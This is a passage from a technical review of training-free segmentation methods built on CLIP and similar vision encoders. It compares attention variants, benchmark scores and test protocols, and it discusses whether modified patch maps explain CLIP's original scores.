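SCLIP doubles the attention output and the local versions do not, so its lead over them may not come only from comparing patches by content. When Hajimiri and colleagues tested key-key attention without doubling, it scored 36.0 on VOC21, lower than the score for a window three patches wide.

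### Attention that ignores the image

Hajimiri and colleagues also tested NACLIP's Gaussian on its own, so that attention ignores what the patches show. These are the averages over eight benchmarks in the full block:

| Attention | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 |
| Fixed Gaussian | 25.9 |
| Key-key | 25.4 |
| Key-key with the Gaussian | 27.9 |

The fixed Gaussian achieves 86% of the gain from NACLIP's complete attention. It beats key-key attention on five of the eight benchmarks and loses on Cityscapes, Context59 and COCO-Stuff. On COCO-Object it scores 16.1, higher than the combined version's 13.9.

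Hajimiri and colleagues found that most of the gain in the full block does not depend on attention following objects. The residual connection still supplies information about each patch, and the Gaussian may help mainly by preventing a few tokens from taking most of the weight. Similarity may still be useful, because the full block also hid the benefit of query-query attention over identity attention.

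Hajimiri and colleagues did not report results for the fixed Gaussian in the reduced block, where attention is the only source of differences between patches. It should score close to NACLIP's 39.4 if moving attention off the dominant tokens is enough, and much lower if attention has to find patches with the same content. A much lower score seems more likely, because a Gaussian this broad gives neighbouring patches almost the same output. Some location information would remain, though, because the test moves a window across the image and computes features separately for each window.

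### The case for query-key attention from earlier layers

Most of these comparisons make query-key attention look harmful, but they test it mainly in the last layer. *ResCLIP* argues that self-self attention loses useful information because it connects a patch only to patches that look similar, while query-key attention can connect parts of an object that look different. In one of the paper's examples, a patch on a cat attends to other parts of cats in the middle layers, but not in the last one.

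ResCLIP averages the query-key attention of layers $s$ to $e$ and mixes it with the self-self attention of an existing method:

$$A=(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{l=s}^{e}A^{(l)}_{qk} \tag{58}$$

The best results came from layers 6 to 9 with $\lambda=0.5$. A second module uses feedback. It takes a first segmentation from CLIP and increases attention between patches that received the same label, with less of an increase for distant patches in a separate region. These are the averages over eight benchmarks:

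| Base method | Alone | With middle-layer attention | With feedback | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLIP | 38.2 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 40.5 |
| ClearCLIP | 38.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| NACLIP | 39.4 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.4 |

Middle-layer attention improves all three methods, so CLIP's query-key attention is useful in at least some layers. But much of NACLIP's gain comes from VOC20, where the score rises from 79.7 to 85.5. The average gain on the other seven benchmarks is about half a point. Since VOC20 scores depend more on naming the main object than on finding its edges, the improvement may come partly from more information about the whole image.

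The results for different layers support the same conclusion. With the feedback module in place, adding attention from layers 6 to 9 raised the VOC20 score from 81.5 to 86.0, while adding attention from layer 1 alone lowered the score to 81.1. On COCO-Object, which includes the background in its scoring, every set of four consecutive layers scored between 34.7 and 35.0.

These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that attention from layer 7 did badly. But they replaced the last layer's attention completely, while ResCLIP keeps half of the self-self attention. ResCLIP's performance also drops when $\lambda=1$. Middle-layer attention therefore seems useful when added to self-self attention, but not as a replacement for it.

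ResCLIP's ablation lacks a control for the mixing itself. Replacing the middle-layer weights with a fixed Gaussian, or with middle-layer weights from a different image, would show whether the gain depends on the correspondences the paper describes.

### Attention from another model

If CLIP's values already match text, replacing only its attention with better attention should improve the map. *ProxyCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by keeping CLIP's values and computing the attention from another vision model's patch similarities.

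An initial experiment tested how well different measures of patch similarity predict whether two patches in COCO-Stuff images have the same label. CLIP's self-self attention did better than its query-key attention, and features from DINO and SAM did much better than either.

ProxyCLIP turns these similarities into attention in the reduced block. With $c_{ij}$ for the cosine between the other model's features at patches $i$ and $j$, and $\bar c$ for the average over all pairs, it computes

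$$B_{ij}=\gamma\,(c_{ij}-\beta\bar c),\qquad a_{ij}\propto\begin{cases}e^{B_{ij}}&\text{if }B_{ij}\ge 0\\[2pt]0&\text{if }B_{ij}<0\end{cases} \tag{59}$$

with $\beta=1.2$ and $\gamma=3$. A patch therefore ignores every patch whose similarity is less than 1.2 times the average. The table compares sources of attention, with the average taken over eight benchmarks. MAE is a model trained to fill in missing parts of images.

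| Source of attention | VOC20 | VOC21 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, query-key | 75.3 | 34.0 | 26.1 |
| CLIP, query-query | 77.7 | 55.2 | 38.2 |
| CLIP, key-key | 77.8 | 55.7 | 38.2 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 |
| SAM | 80.4 | 59.3 | 40.8 |
| DINO, 16-pixel patches | 79.7 | 59.3 | 41.1 |
| DINO, 8-pixel patches | 80.3 | 61.3 | 42.3 |

This is strong evidence that attention matters once the block is reduced, because every row uses CLIP's value vectors and the average still ranges from 26.1 to 42.3. Replacing query-key with query-query attention changes the VOC20 score by only 2.4 points but the VOC21 score by 21.2, the same pattern as in NACLIP.

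Most of the improvement comes from CLIP's own features. Replacing query-key attention with query-query attention gains 12.1 points. Switching to DINO with patches the same size as CLIP's adds another 2.9, and DINO's smaller patches add the last 1.2 by giving a finer grid. Using another model does not always help, since MAE does worse than CLIP's own self-self attention.

How ProxyCLIP turns similarities into weights matters even more than which model they come from. With the same DINO features, a plain softmax over the cosines averages 25.0. Adding the shift and the scaling raises this to 29.5, and also excluding patches with negative $B_{ij}$ raises it to 42.3. Subtracting the constant $\beta\bar c$ from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the shift matters only because it sets the threshold for exclusion.

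An example shows why the threshold has such a large effect. Suppose a dog covers 5% of the patches, and a dog patch has a similarity of 0.7 with the dog and 0.2 with everything else. A plain softmax puts this much of its attention on the dog:

$$\frac{0.05\,e^{0.7}}{0.05\,e^{0.7}+0.95\,e^{0.2}}\approx 0.08 \tag{60}$$

With $\gamma=3$, the share rises to 0.19. If the average similarity in the image is 0.25, the threshold is 0.3, and excluding everything below it raises the share to 1. Each background patch had a small weight, but there were so many that together they dominated the weighted average.

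In a separate test on COCO-Stuff, Lan and colleagues used a fixed threshold without the scaling. With DINO, a threshold of 0.4 gave 25.8, close to the full procedure's 26.5. With SAM, the same threshold gave only 14.0. SAM needed a threshold of 0.8 because its features are more alike overall.

Using the attention weights from DINO's last layer gave an average score of 24.1, about the same as using a plain softmax over DINO's features. DINO was trained without text, so attention that spreads too widely for segmentation is not specific to models trained on captions.

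### Attention within masks

*CorrCLIP* tests more directly which connections between patches help. In its main analysis, each patch at first attends only to patches that human annotations put in the same class. The experiment then gradually adds patches from other classes, starting with either the most or the least similar, as measured by DINO. On COCO-Stuff, restricting attention to the same class improves segmentation a lot, and adding patches from other classes makes it worse in either order. Attention within a single object is enough for a large improvement. The paper reports the same pattern on the other benchmarks.

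This supports the view that attention links the wrong patches, but it probably overstates how much correcting those links could help, because the same annotations define the allowed connections and determine the score. If each patch averages only over its own annotated region, the features change exactly at the true boundary, so the map's outline comes from the annotations rather than from CLIP. CLIPtrase's similar test gave a much smaller gain, less than one point, and it is not clear why.

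CorrCLIP's actual method replaces the annotations with masks from SAM. It starts with MetaCLIP's weights and ClearCLIP's reduced block, which uses query-query attention, then adds its components one at a time. The averages are over VOC21, Context60, COCO-Object, ADE20K and Cityscapes.

| Version | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Query-query attention in the reduced block | 33.5 |
| Attention only within SAM's masks | 43.0 |
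| Similarities from DINO | 43.6 |
| Majority vote within each mask | 46.4 |
| Additional features | 47.8 |

Restricting attention to SAM's masks gives by far the largest gain. The majority vote only changes the labels after the model has produced them, so it doesn't involve attention.

Another ablation keeps the masks and varies the attention weights inside them. The average score is 44.9 with query-key weights, 46.8 with equal weights, 47.2 with query-query weights and 47.5 with DINO's similarities. Once the mask has excluded most of the wrong patches, favouring the most similar of the rest makes little difference. CLIP's query-key weights do worse than equal weights, so they seem to favour unhelpful patches even within a region.

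These runs also include the majority vote and the additional features. The vote gives every patch in a mask the same label, which hides many differences between the patches inside it. The weights might therefore matter more without the vote.

### What the missing combinations leave open

For segmentation with ViT-B/16, the evidence supports removing the residual connection and replacing the last layer's query-key attention. It supports removing the feed-forward network only if the residual connection is removed too. Excluding patches that show something else from a patch's attention seems to matter more than how that attention is divided among the rest. Small differences between methods from different papers are much weaker evidence, since the average for unmodified CLIP ranges from 10.1 to 14.1 over the same eight benchmarks.

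Small windows, attention from the first five layers and random projection matrices all did well in the full block, but the papers that introduced these tests did not repeat them in the reduced block, where they would make the role of attention clearer. If a random matrix still matched $W_q$ there, that would show that the tokens entering the last block hold most of the information about which patches belong together. If small windows also came close to query-query attention, nearness would be almost as good a guide as similarity to which patches belong together.

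A threshold could also be tested on CLIP's own features. Wang and colleagues found that sharpening query-key attention did not help, but query-query similarities rank patches much better. Comparing results with and without ProxyCLIP's exclusion step would show how much of DINO's advantage comes from better similarities. Lan and colleagues do not say whether their tests with CLIP's queries and keys included that step.

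These experiments also leave the inverted heatmaps largely unexplained, because they measure segmentation and not whether a label's map is brighter on the object than on the background. CLIP Surgery's ablation did measure this, and changing the attention in the last block was enough to reverse the map. A corresponding test of the residual connection would remove only that connection, keep CLIP's original attention and measure the mean score contrast. If the map stayed inverted, the residual connection could be a major cause of poor segmentation without causing the inversion.

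## Other models and other test protocols

Most of the comparisons so far used ViT-B/16, one of CLIP's smaller image encoders. ViT-L/14 has 24 blocks instead of 12 and classifies images more accurately, but its patch maps are worse. Lan and colleagues tested both sizes on the five benchmarks without a background class.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 12.6 | 5.4 |
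| MaskCLIP | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP, rerun | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| GEM | 37.2 | 31.7 |
| ClearCLIP | 37.5 | 34.5 |

On the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, MaskCLIP loses half its score and SCLIP a third, while ClearCLIP loses only three points. Changing only the attention therefore transfers badly. When the rest of ViT-L/14's last block was kept, query-query and key-key attention did even worse than CLIP's own query-key attention. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the residual connection, which is much larger relative to the attention output than in the smaller encoder. When they removed the residual connection and the feed-forward network but kept each method's attention, MaskCLIP's score rose from 13.7 to 29.1 and SCLIP's from 23.6 to 34.7.

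ClearCLIP's changes also work on models with other training data. BLIP, in the last row, learned to write captions as well as match them.

| Model | Base size, before → after | Large size, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.6 → 37.5 | 5.4 → 34.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 13.8 → 37.9 | 11.4 → 31.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 11.0 → 36.4 | 8.0 → 34.2 |
| BLIP | 11.4 → 32.7 | 7.2 → 22.4 |

The gains are not specific to OpenAI's weights, then, and neither is the penalty for size.

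### Repairing the earlier layers

Two later methods remove the size penalty by using more than the last block. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) measured how well the similarity between two patches predicts whether they show the same class. The prediction gets worse over the two layers before the final one in ViT-B/16, but over the seven before it in ViT-L/14. The match with text improves only slightly in those layers.

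Their method, LHT-CLIP, therefore gives the residual connection more weight in those layers:

$$\hat X=(1+\alpha)X+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(X)),\qquad Z=(1+\alpha)\hat X+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat X)) \tag{61}$$

with $\alpha=0.1$. In ViT-L/14 this applies to blocks 17 to 23, which makes 14 steps. The input to block 17 ends up with a weight of $1.1^{14}\approx3.8$, while the output of the last feed-forward network in that range gets only 0.9. This may seem to contradict ClearCLIP, which removes the residual connection, but ClearCLIP removes it only in the last block. In earlier blocks, a stronger residual connection preserves local content that the later layers would otherwise dilute.

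LHT-CLIP also replaces outlier tokens and averages each patch with others that are similar according to a few selected attention heads. Added to ClearCLIP, it raises the average over eight benchmarks to 42.7 with both model sizes, from 39.2 with ViT-B/16 and 34.9 with ViT-L/14.

In a cruder version, Zhou and colleagues skipped blocks 20 to 23 of CLIP's ViT-L/14, feeding the output of block 19 directly into block 24, and kept LHT-CLIP's other two additions. This follows a finding that Perception Encoder, an image encoder Meta released in 2025, has its best features for many tasks in an intermediate layer. The cruder version scored 40.8, well above ClearCLIP's 34.9. More than half of the drop from 42.7 comes from VOC20, where naming the main object matters most. Zhou and colleagues did not test Perception Encoder itself.

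The other method is CLIPSeg, from *Unveiling the Knowledge of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025). It computes attention from the keys of a middle layer and combines local content from the last three layers. Switching from last-layer to middle-layer keys raised the average over four benchmarks from 24.2 to 29.6 with ViT-B/16 and from 26.2 to 32.6 with the larger ViT-L/14, which does better here.

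LHT-CLIP and CLIPSeg involve no training, but both use labelled images to choose their settings. LHT-CLIP selects its attention heads and other settings using 1,000 labelled training images. CLIPSeg selects its layer using COCO-Stuff, which is also one of its test benchmarks.

### Models without a class token

SigLIP, a Google model trained to match images with text, has no class token. After the last block, a pooling head with one learned query $q$ attends to all the patch outputs. With keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ computed from those outputs, and leaving out the split into heads, the image vector is

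$$u=\sum_j a_j\,v_jW_o,\qquad a_j=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad y=u+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u)) \tag{62}$$

where MLP is a small feed-forward network. On this model ClearCLIP's changes fail. Zhou and colleagues report these mIoU scores for a base-size SigLIP:

| Method | VOC20 | Cityscapes | Context59 | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SigLIP | 48.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
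| With ClearCLIP's changes | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| With LHT-CLIP | 59.1 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

Changing SigLIP's last block probably gives its pooling head inputs unlike those it was trained on. The parts of the last block's patch computation that ClearCLIP changes do not affect CLIP's score, but in SigLIP they all feed into equation (62), so removing them takes away something the model uses. LHT-CLIP leaves SigLIP's last block unchanged and modifies only earlier layers, which raises the average from 22.1 to 26.9.

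For SigLIP, the closest counterpart to MaskCLIP would be to pass each patch's value through the pooling head separately, much as MaskCLIP does with CLIP's ResNets.

Results for its successor, SigLIP 2, show why the pooling head can't be left out. *RADSeg* (Alama, Jariwala and colleagues, 2025) measured the average cosine between each model's image vector and its patch outputs on 1,000 photographs. It was 0.36 for a base-size CLIP model trained on filtered data, but about zero for SigLIP 2 at every size. The pooling head moves the image vector into a different part of the space, so raw patch outputs can't be expected to match text.

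The patches can still hold useful local information. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its large model beats the much bigger OpenCLIP G/14 at open-vocabulary segmentation. But that test uses Cat-Seg, a framework that trains on labelled masks, so it does not show how well the patches match text without training.

### RADIO

RADIO is a vision transformer trained to reproduce the features of several other models, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and SAM. It has a class token for each of these models, and a small adapter network maps each token into the corresponding model's feature space. Alama and colleagues applied the adapter for SigLIP 2's image vector to RADIO's patches, although it had been trained only on the class token. The resulting maps averaged 44.6 over the five benchmarks without a background class, compared with 0.7 for the adapter meant for SigLIP 2's patches.

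RADIO's maps are good enough that the CLIP methods have little left to fix:

| Attention in RADIO's last block | Average mIoU |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44.6 |
| NACLIP's | 44.5 |
| ResCLIP's | 45.2 |
| ProxyCLIP's, with RADIO's version of SAM features | 46.1 |
| RADSeg's | 46.6 |

RADSeg compares the patches' final outputs, excludes pairs with a negative cosine similarity, and runs the last block again with the resulting weights. A second step averages similar patches across the whole image, which brings the score to 48.0.

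RADIO's training includes a loss on the patch features, and its extra register tokens are meant to keep outliers out of them. This probably explains why NACLIP's attention, which is very useful in CLIP, doesn't improve RADIO.

RADIOv3's score also varies with model size, but not in a consistent direction. The base version scores 44.6 and the huge version 41.2, but the large version scores only 0.9. The large version's patches have an average cosine similarity of −0.04 with the class token, so an adapter fitted to the class token doesn't work on them. Alama and colleagues suggest that smaller models have to share more structure between the class token and the patches, but they did not test this by training models of different sizes.

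### Encoders trained to align patches with text

TIPS, an encoder from Google DeepMind, allows a cleaner test of whether larger models score lower because of their size. It learns from captions and from predicting the features of masked patches. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest TIPS model scored 11.4 on Context59, while a smaller one trained to imitate it scored 33.5.

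Among models of the same size, ViT-L, standard training gave 6.9. Training a student to imitate that model gave 16.0 with 75% of the patches masked and 31.4 with none masked. The student far outperformed its teacher at the same size, so the training matters more than the number of parameters. In standard training, the patch loss constrains only the masked patches. Starting the student from the teacher's weights brought the score back down to 6.4, even with nothing masked.

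Cao and colleagues therefore extended the loss to visible patches during the original training. This raised the largest TIPS model's score on ADE20K from 3.5 to 17.6. They report state-of-the-art zero-shot segmentation with the complete TIPSv2 recipe.

The table compares unmodified patch maps from encoders trained with a patch loss to modified patch maps from CLIP. The scores come from different papers that used different image sizes, so only large differences mean much.

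| Encoder and method | Context59 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, unmodified | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ClearCLIP | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIPSeg | 41.3 | 22.3 |
| TIPS ViT-L, unmodified | 33.5 | 20.8 |
| RADIOv3 base, unmodified | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| RADIOv3 base, RADSeg | 45.6 | 29.0 |

With the best changes to its attention, CLIP with its original weights matches some encoders whose training covered patch features. But RADIO, with its attention unchanged, scores about the same as the modified CLIP on Context59 and higher on ADE20K.

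### Current results at three image sizes

Alama and colleagues reran the main methods at three image sizes, without mask refinement. The shorter side was 336 pixels at the small size, 336 to 576 at the medium size and 672 to 896 at the large size, with larger values for Cityscapes. The scores are averages over the five benchmarks without a background class, for base-size models. They were recomputed from the individual scores because three of the printed averages are slightly wrong.

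| Method | Models used | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACLIP | CLIP | 38.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| ResCLIP | CLIP | 39.5 | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| ProxyCLIP | CLIP, DINO | 40.5 | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| SC-CLIP | CLIP | 42.4 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| TextRegion | CLIP, SAM 2 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Trident | CLIP, DINO, SAM | 43.3 | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| RADSeg | RADIO | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| RADSeg with SAM's decoder | RADIO, part of SAM | 48.7 | 50.0 | 49.2 |

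SC-CLIP, which uses only CLIP, comes within a point of Trident at the first two sizes. RADSeg leads by about three points or more at every size, but it is training-free in a weaker sense, since the RADIO model it uses learned from SAM and DINOv2. *NERVE*, a 2026 method that uses attention from the image generator Stable Diffusion, reports state-of-the-art overall results on seven benchmarks without mask refinement.

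Increasing the image size from the medium to the large setting lowers NACLIP's VOC20 score from 80.3 to 72.6 but raises its Cityscapes score from 36.0 to 36.7. The encoder processes the image in 336-pixel windows. On VOC, a window spans the image's whole shorter side at the medium setting but only half of it at the large one, so at the large setting it often contains only part of the main object. Cityscapes images show street scenes with many small objects, which benefit from the extra detail.

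Wang and colleagues varied the size and the window separately for SCLIP:

| Shorter side | Window | Step | VOC21 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 224 | 112 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| 336 | 224 | 112 | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| 336 | 336 | 112 | 58.6 | 34.1 | 21.9 |
| 448 | 224 | 112 | 60.4 | 35.3 | 23.4 |
| 448 | 448 | 224 | 58.9 | 34.3 | 22.1 |

The fourth setting needs about nine times as much computation as the first and brings SCLIP within 0.6 points of ClearCLIP's published scores of 35.9 on Context59 and 23.9 on COCO-Stuff. ClearCLIP's tests used images with a shorter side of 448 pixels, while SCLIP's published results used 336, so comparing the published scores directly overstates ClearCLIP's lead.

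### Class names and the background

Class names can affect scores more than image size does. When Lan and colleagues reran SCLIP without the reworded class names, its VOC21 score fell from 59.1 to 51.4, but its scores on the other seven benchmarks stayed within 3.1 points of the published ones. The rerun also used larger images, but larger images did not lower the score in SCLIP's own tests, so the names probably account for most of the drop.

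VOC21 is especially sensitive to how its background class is described, because that class covers everything outside twenty kinds of object. The word "background" describes a wall or a lawn poorly, and a list of things that often appear behind objects would match patches of wall or lawn better.

Differences in test protocol can change which method scores higher. In their published results on VOC21, SCLIP scores 59.1 and ClearCLIP scores 51.8. In Lan and colleagues' rerun, ClearCLIP leads by 0.4 points. The LHT-CLIP paper lists 59.7 for SCLIP and 57.0 for ClearCLIP.

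Other papers, including GEM's, use a threshold to label the background. Zohra and colleagues try a range of thresholds on VOC and report the best score. Alama and colleagues leave the background out, which avoids the need for a threshold but also removes the harder part of the test. They acknowledge that current benchmarks mainly test whether a model can pick which of several labels fits a pixel best, and that deciding whether a single label fits at all would be harder.

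### Mask refinement and copied baselines

Refining the finished masks with PAMR raises some scores and lowers others. Wang and colleagues found that it raised MaskCLIP's score on VOC21 from 43.4 to 52.0 but lowered it on VOC20 from 74.9 to 72.1. An earlier paper found that PAMR made MaskCLIP worse overall, but Wang and colleagues got an average gain by searching for better settings. In the CLIPSeg paper, refinement raises SCLIP's score on VOC20 from 77.9 to 79.4 but lowers ClearCLIP's from 80.9 to 74.1.

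Baselines copied from other papers add further differences. For MaskCLIP on Cityscapes with ViT-B/16, the LHT-CLIP paper lists 16.4 and the CLIPSeg paper 22.3, in addition to the 12.6 and 24.9 already mentioned. The 24.9 comes from Wang and colleagues, who reported the better of their own result and the existing one. Using 24.9 instead of 12.6 raises MaskCLIP's average over five benchmarks by 2.5 points.

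Some differences in reported scores are probably copying errors. In the LHT-CLIP paper, CLIP Surgery's scores match those of GroupViT, a different model, on seven of eight benchmarks. One of the matching scores is 15.3 on COCO-Stuff, where CLIP Surgery's own paper reports 21.9. The LHT-CLIP paper also lists SCLIP at 32.2 on Cityscapes with ViT-L/14, which is SCLIP's published score for ViT-B/16. Lan and colleagues measured 17.0 with ViT-L/14.

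### Rankings under a common protocol

Liu and colleagues ran four earlier methods and CLIPSeg on three encoders, with mask refinement in every run. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks. ClearCLIP's first two averages are recomputed because the printed ones don't match its individual scores.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLIP | 29.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
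| ClearCLIP | 29.3 | 27.2 | 27.9 |
| GEM | 29.2 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| CLIPtrase | 28.5 | 22.9 | 25.5 |
| CLIPSeg | 33.1 | 35.7 | 37.4 |

On ViT-B/16, SCLIP, ClearCLIP and GEM score within a point of each other here, and their order differs from the earlier one. Without refinement, ClearCLIP comes first and SCLIP last. On the large encoders, ClearCLIP and GEM beat SCLIP, as they did in Lan and colleagues' tests, but which of the two leads depends on the model.

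MaskCLIP ranks below all three on ViT-B/16 whichever Cityscapes score is used, because even the most favourable one leaves it several points behind. Among newer methods that use only CLIP, SC-CLIP beats ResCLIP and ResCLIP beats NACLIP at all three image sizes that Alama and colleagues tested. ProxyCLIP's lead over ResCLIP reverses on the largest images.

CLIPSeg and RADSeg have the largest leads, but in both cases the people who ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

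## The argument over whether a modified map explains the original score

A modified map that localizes objects well may still not explain anything about the original CLIP, such as why the model gave a photograph a high score for "dog".

Of the main papers, only the one on CLIP Surgery claims that its modified map explains the original score. Li and colleagues reject methods that add layers, other models or fine-tuning because these "do not explain the original CLIP model", and they present CLIP Surgery as a way to make CLIP itself more transparent. The other papers have more modest aims. Wang and colleagues treat CLIP's last block as a decoder for the new task and call the result a segmentation-adapted model. Hajimiri and colleagues say they replaced query-key attention because CLIP learned it for a purpose other than segmentation. Lan and colleagues write about CLIP's "intrinsic localization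 properties", which is a claim about what the model contains, not about its scores.

### The case that the map explains CLIP

Methods that use only CLIP compute the map from CLIP's weights, without labelled images or other models. If the map correctly localizes a dog, the information needed to do so must have come from CLIP's training.

The map and the score also have the same ingredients. The class token's last attention output is a weighted sum of projected values, and MaskCLIP displays those same projected values one by one. For CLIP Surgery the parallel goes further. Leaving out the split into heads, one can write the class token's final state $z_0$ next to the vector $\hat z_i$ that the second path computes for patch $i$:

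$$z_0=x_0^{(7)}+\sum_{l=7}^{12}\Big(\sum_j a_{0j}^{(l)}\,v_j^{(l)}W_o^{(l)}+f_0^{(l)}\Big),\qquad \hat z_i=x_i^{(7)}+\sum_{l=7}^{12}\sum_j b_{ij}^{(l)}\,v_j^{(l)}W_o^{(l)} \tag{63}$$

Here $f_0^{(l)}$ is the output of the feed-forward network at the class token, and $b_{ij}^{(l)}$ is the value-value attention from patch $i$ to patch $j$. Both sums add the same values from the same six blocks. The second path computes roughly what the class token would have accumulated if it had started from patch $i$ and attended only to patches that resemble patch $i$.

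The missing feed-forward networks may matter little. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks in OpenCLIP with their averages over ImageNet. Classification accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.0% with ViT-B/16 and from 75.3% to 74.1% with ViT-L/14. The same replacement in the attention layers made a large difference only for the last four. GEM's second path covers four blocks, and CLIP Surgery's covers those and two more. However, this test measures which label scores highest, and it would not detect a feed-forward network that added the same large amount to every image's vector.

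Finally, Li and colleagues stress that the second path preserves CLIP's original output, so nobody has to trade performance for interpretability.

### What one patch contributes to the score

To judge this case, one needs an expression for what a patch actually contributes. Let $v_i^{(m)}$ be the value of patch $i$ in head $m$ of the last block, and $W_o^{(m)}$ the rows of the output projection that belong to this head. In the final layer normalization, let $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviation of the class token's channels and $\gamma$ the learned scale. Apart from the division by $\sigma_0$ and the learned offset, the normalization combines with the projection $P$ into a single matrix $\bar P=(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P$. With $\hat t$ for the text vector scaled to length 1, the direct contribution of patch $i$ is

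$$c_i(t)=\frac{1}{\sigma_0\lVert y_0\rVert}\sum_{m=1}^{H}a_{0i}^{(m)}\Big(v_i^{(m)}W_o^{(m)}\bar P\cdot\hat t\Big),\qquad s(I,t)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}c_i(t)+r(t) \tag{64}$$

Each term in the sum over heads is an attention weight times the dot product of a projected value and the text embedding $\hat t$. The weight is the patch's share of the class token's attention, the projected value is the content the patch contributes, and the dot product measures how well that content matches the text.

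The remainder $r(t)$ consists of the class token's state before the last block, the last feed-forward network and the learned offset. It is not small. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives the full sum over layers, heads and tokens. For ViT-B/16, this sum has 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 attention terms, and only 2,364 of them come from the last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues add up the contributions from all the attention layers, so their maps leave out less.

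For CLIP's ResNets, splitting up the last layer comes much closer to accounting for the whole score. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the final attention pooling into heads and tokens in the same way. Only the scaling to unit length follows that layer, so the terms add up exactly to the score, ignoring bias terms. One of the terms comes from the average of the whole grid, which has no position.

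The text enters equation (64) only at the end. CLIP's image encoder never receives it, so the attention weights are the same for "dog" and for "grass". *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which studies how to detect questions unrelated to an image, found in tests that a CLIP-style encoder attends to visually salient patches whether or not they match the question.

This helps explain why segmentation can work without the class token's weights. With only one head, $a_{0i}$ would multiply every label's match at patch $i$ by the same positive number, so the best label would stay the same. With twelve heads, the ranking can change because the class token may weight different heads more heavily at different patches. In a heatmap, the weights matter even with one head, since they differ from patch to patch.

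### What normalization does to the sum

Despite its form, equation (64) is not linear, because $\sigma_0$ and $\lVert y_0\rVert$ depend on the whole class token. Gandelsman and colleagues take the mean and standard deviation from the model's forward pass on the image, fold the scale into the projection and split the constant offset equally among the terms. The equal split adds the same amount at every position, so it doesn't change the shape of a heatmap.

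The terms then add up correctly for that one image. They don't predict how the score would change if a patch were removed, because that would also change $\sigma_0$, the length of $y_0$, the output of the last feed-forward network and the attention weights on all the other patches.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, handle the later steps with a gradient instead. Let $o_0$ be the class token's attention output in the last layer. They compute

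$$H_i=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i\,w\cdot v_i\big),\qquad w=\frac{\partial s(I,t)}{\partial o_0} \tag{65}$$

The gradient $w$ replaces the projection and the text vector. It accounts for every step between the attention output and the score when changes in $o_0$ are small, but is only an approximation when they are large.

### The same map for two different scores

Suppose an image has one dog patch and two grass patches, whose values have similarities of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3 to "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, the example has one head and ignores normalization and the remainder. Two encoders compute these same values, but their class tokens attend differently.

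| Class token's weights | From the dog patch | From each grass patch | Total | Share from grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 7% |

In the first encoder, grass supplies 73% of the score for "dog". In the second, the dog patch supplies 93%. A map of the values is 1.0 on the dog and 0.3 on the grass in both cases, so it describes the second score well and the first badly. A reader can't tell from the map which encoder produced it.

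Averaging the values over similar patches doesn't help. Value-value and key-key attention between patches don't use the class token's query in that layer, so those maps would also be identical for the two encoders. With query-query attention, that query affects only how much weight the patches give the class token.

The example is a weaker objection when the map is meant to explain why CLIP chose "dog" over another label. Suppose the three patches match "cat" at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. In each encoder, the grass adds the same amount to both scores, so the dog patch accounts for all of the lead "dog" has over "cat". Subtracting the value map for "cat" from the one for "dog" would show this correctly. The subtraction fails, however, when the background matches one label better than the other. If grass matches "cat" at only 0.2, it accounts for 64% of the lead in the first encoder and 5% in the second.

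Gandelsman and colleagues make a similar correction to their contribution maps. For their segmentation test, they subtract the average map over all the ImageNet class descriptions, much as feature surgery subtracts what a list of labels has in common. They also subtract one text's map from another's to show which regions make the image match one text better than the other.

A patch can contribute to the score and still make it lower than it would be without that patch. In the first encoder, grass supplies most of the score of 0.37. If the encoder could no longer attend to the grass, the softmax would put all the weight on the dog patch, and the score would rise to 1.0. A map that accurately shows each patch's contribution may therefore be misleading about the effect of removing a patch, and vice versa.

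### Backgrounds in a real score

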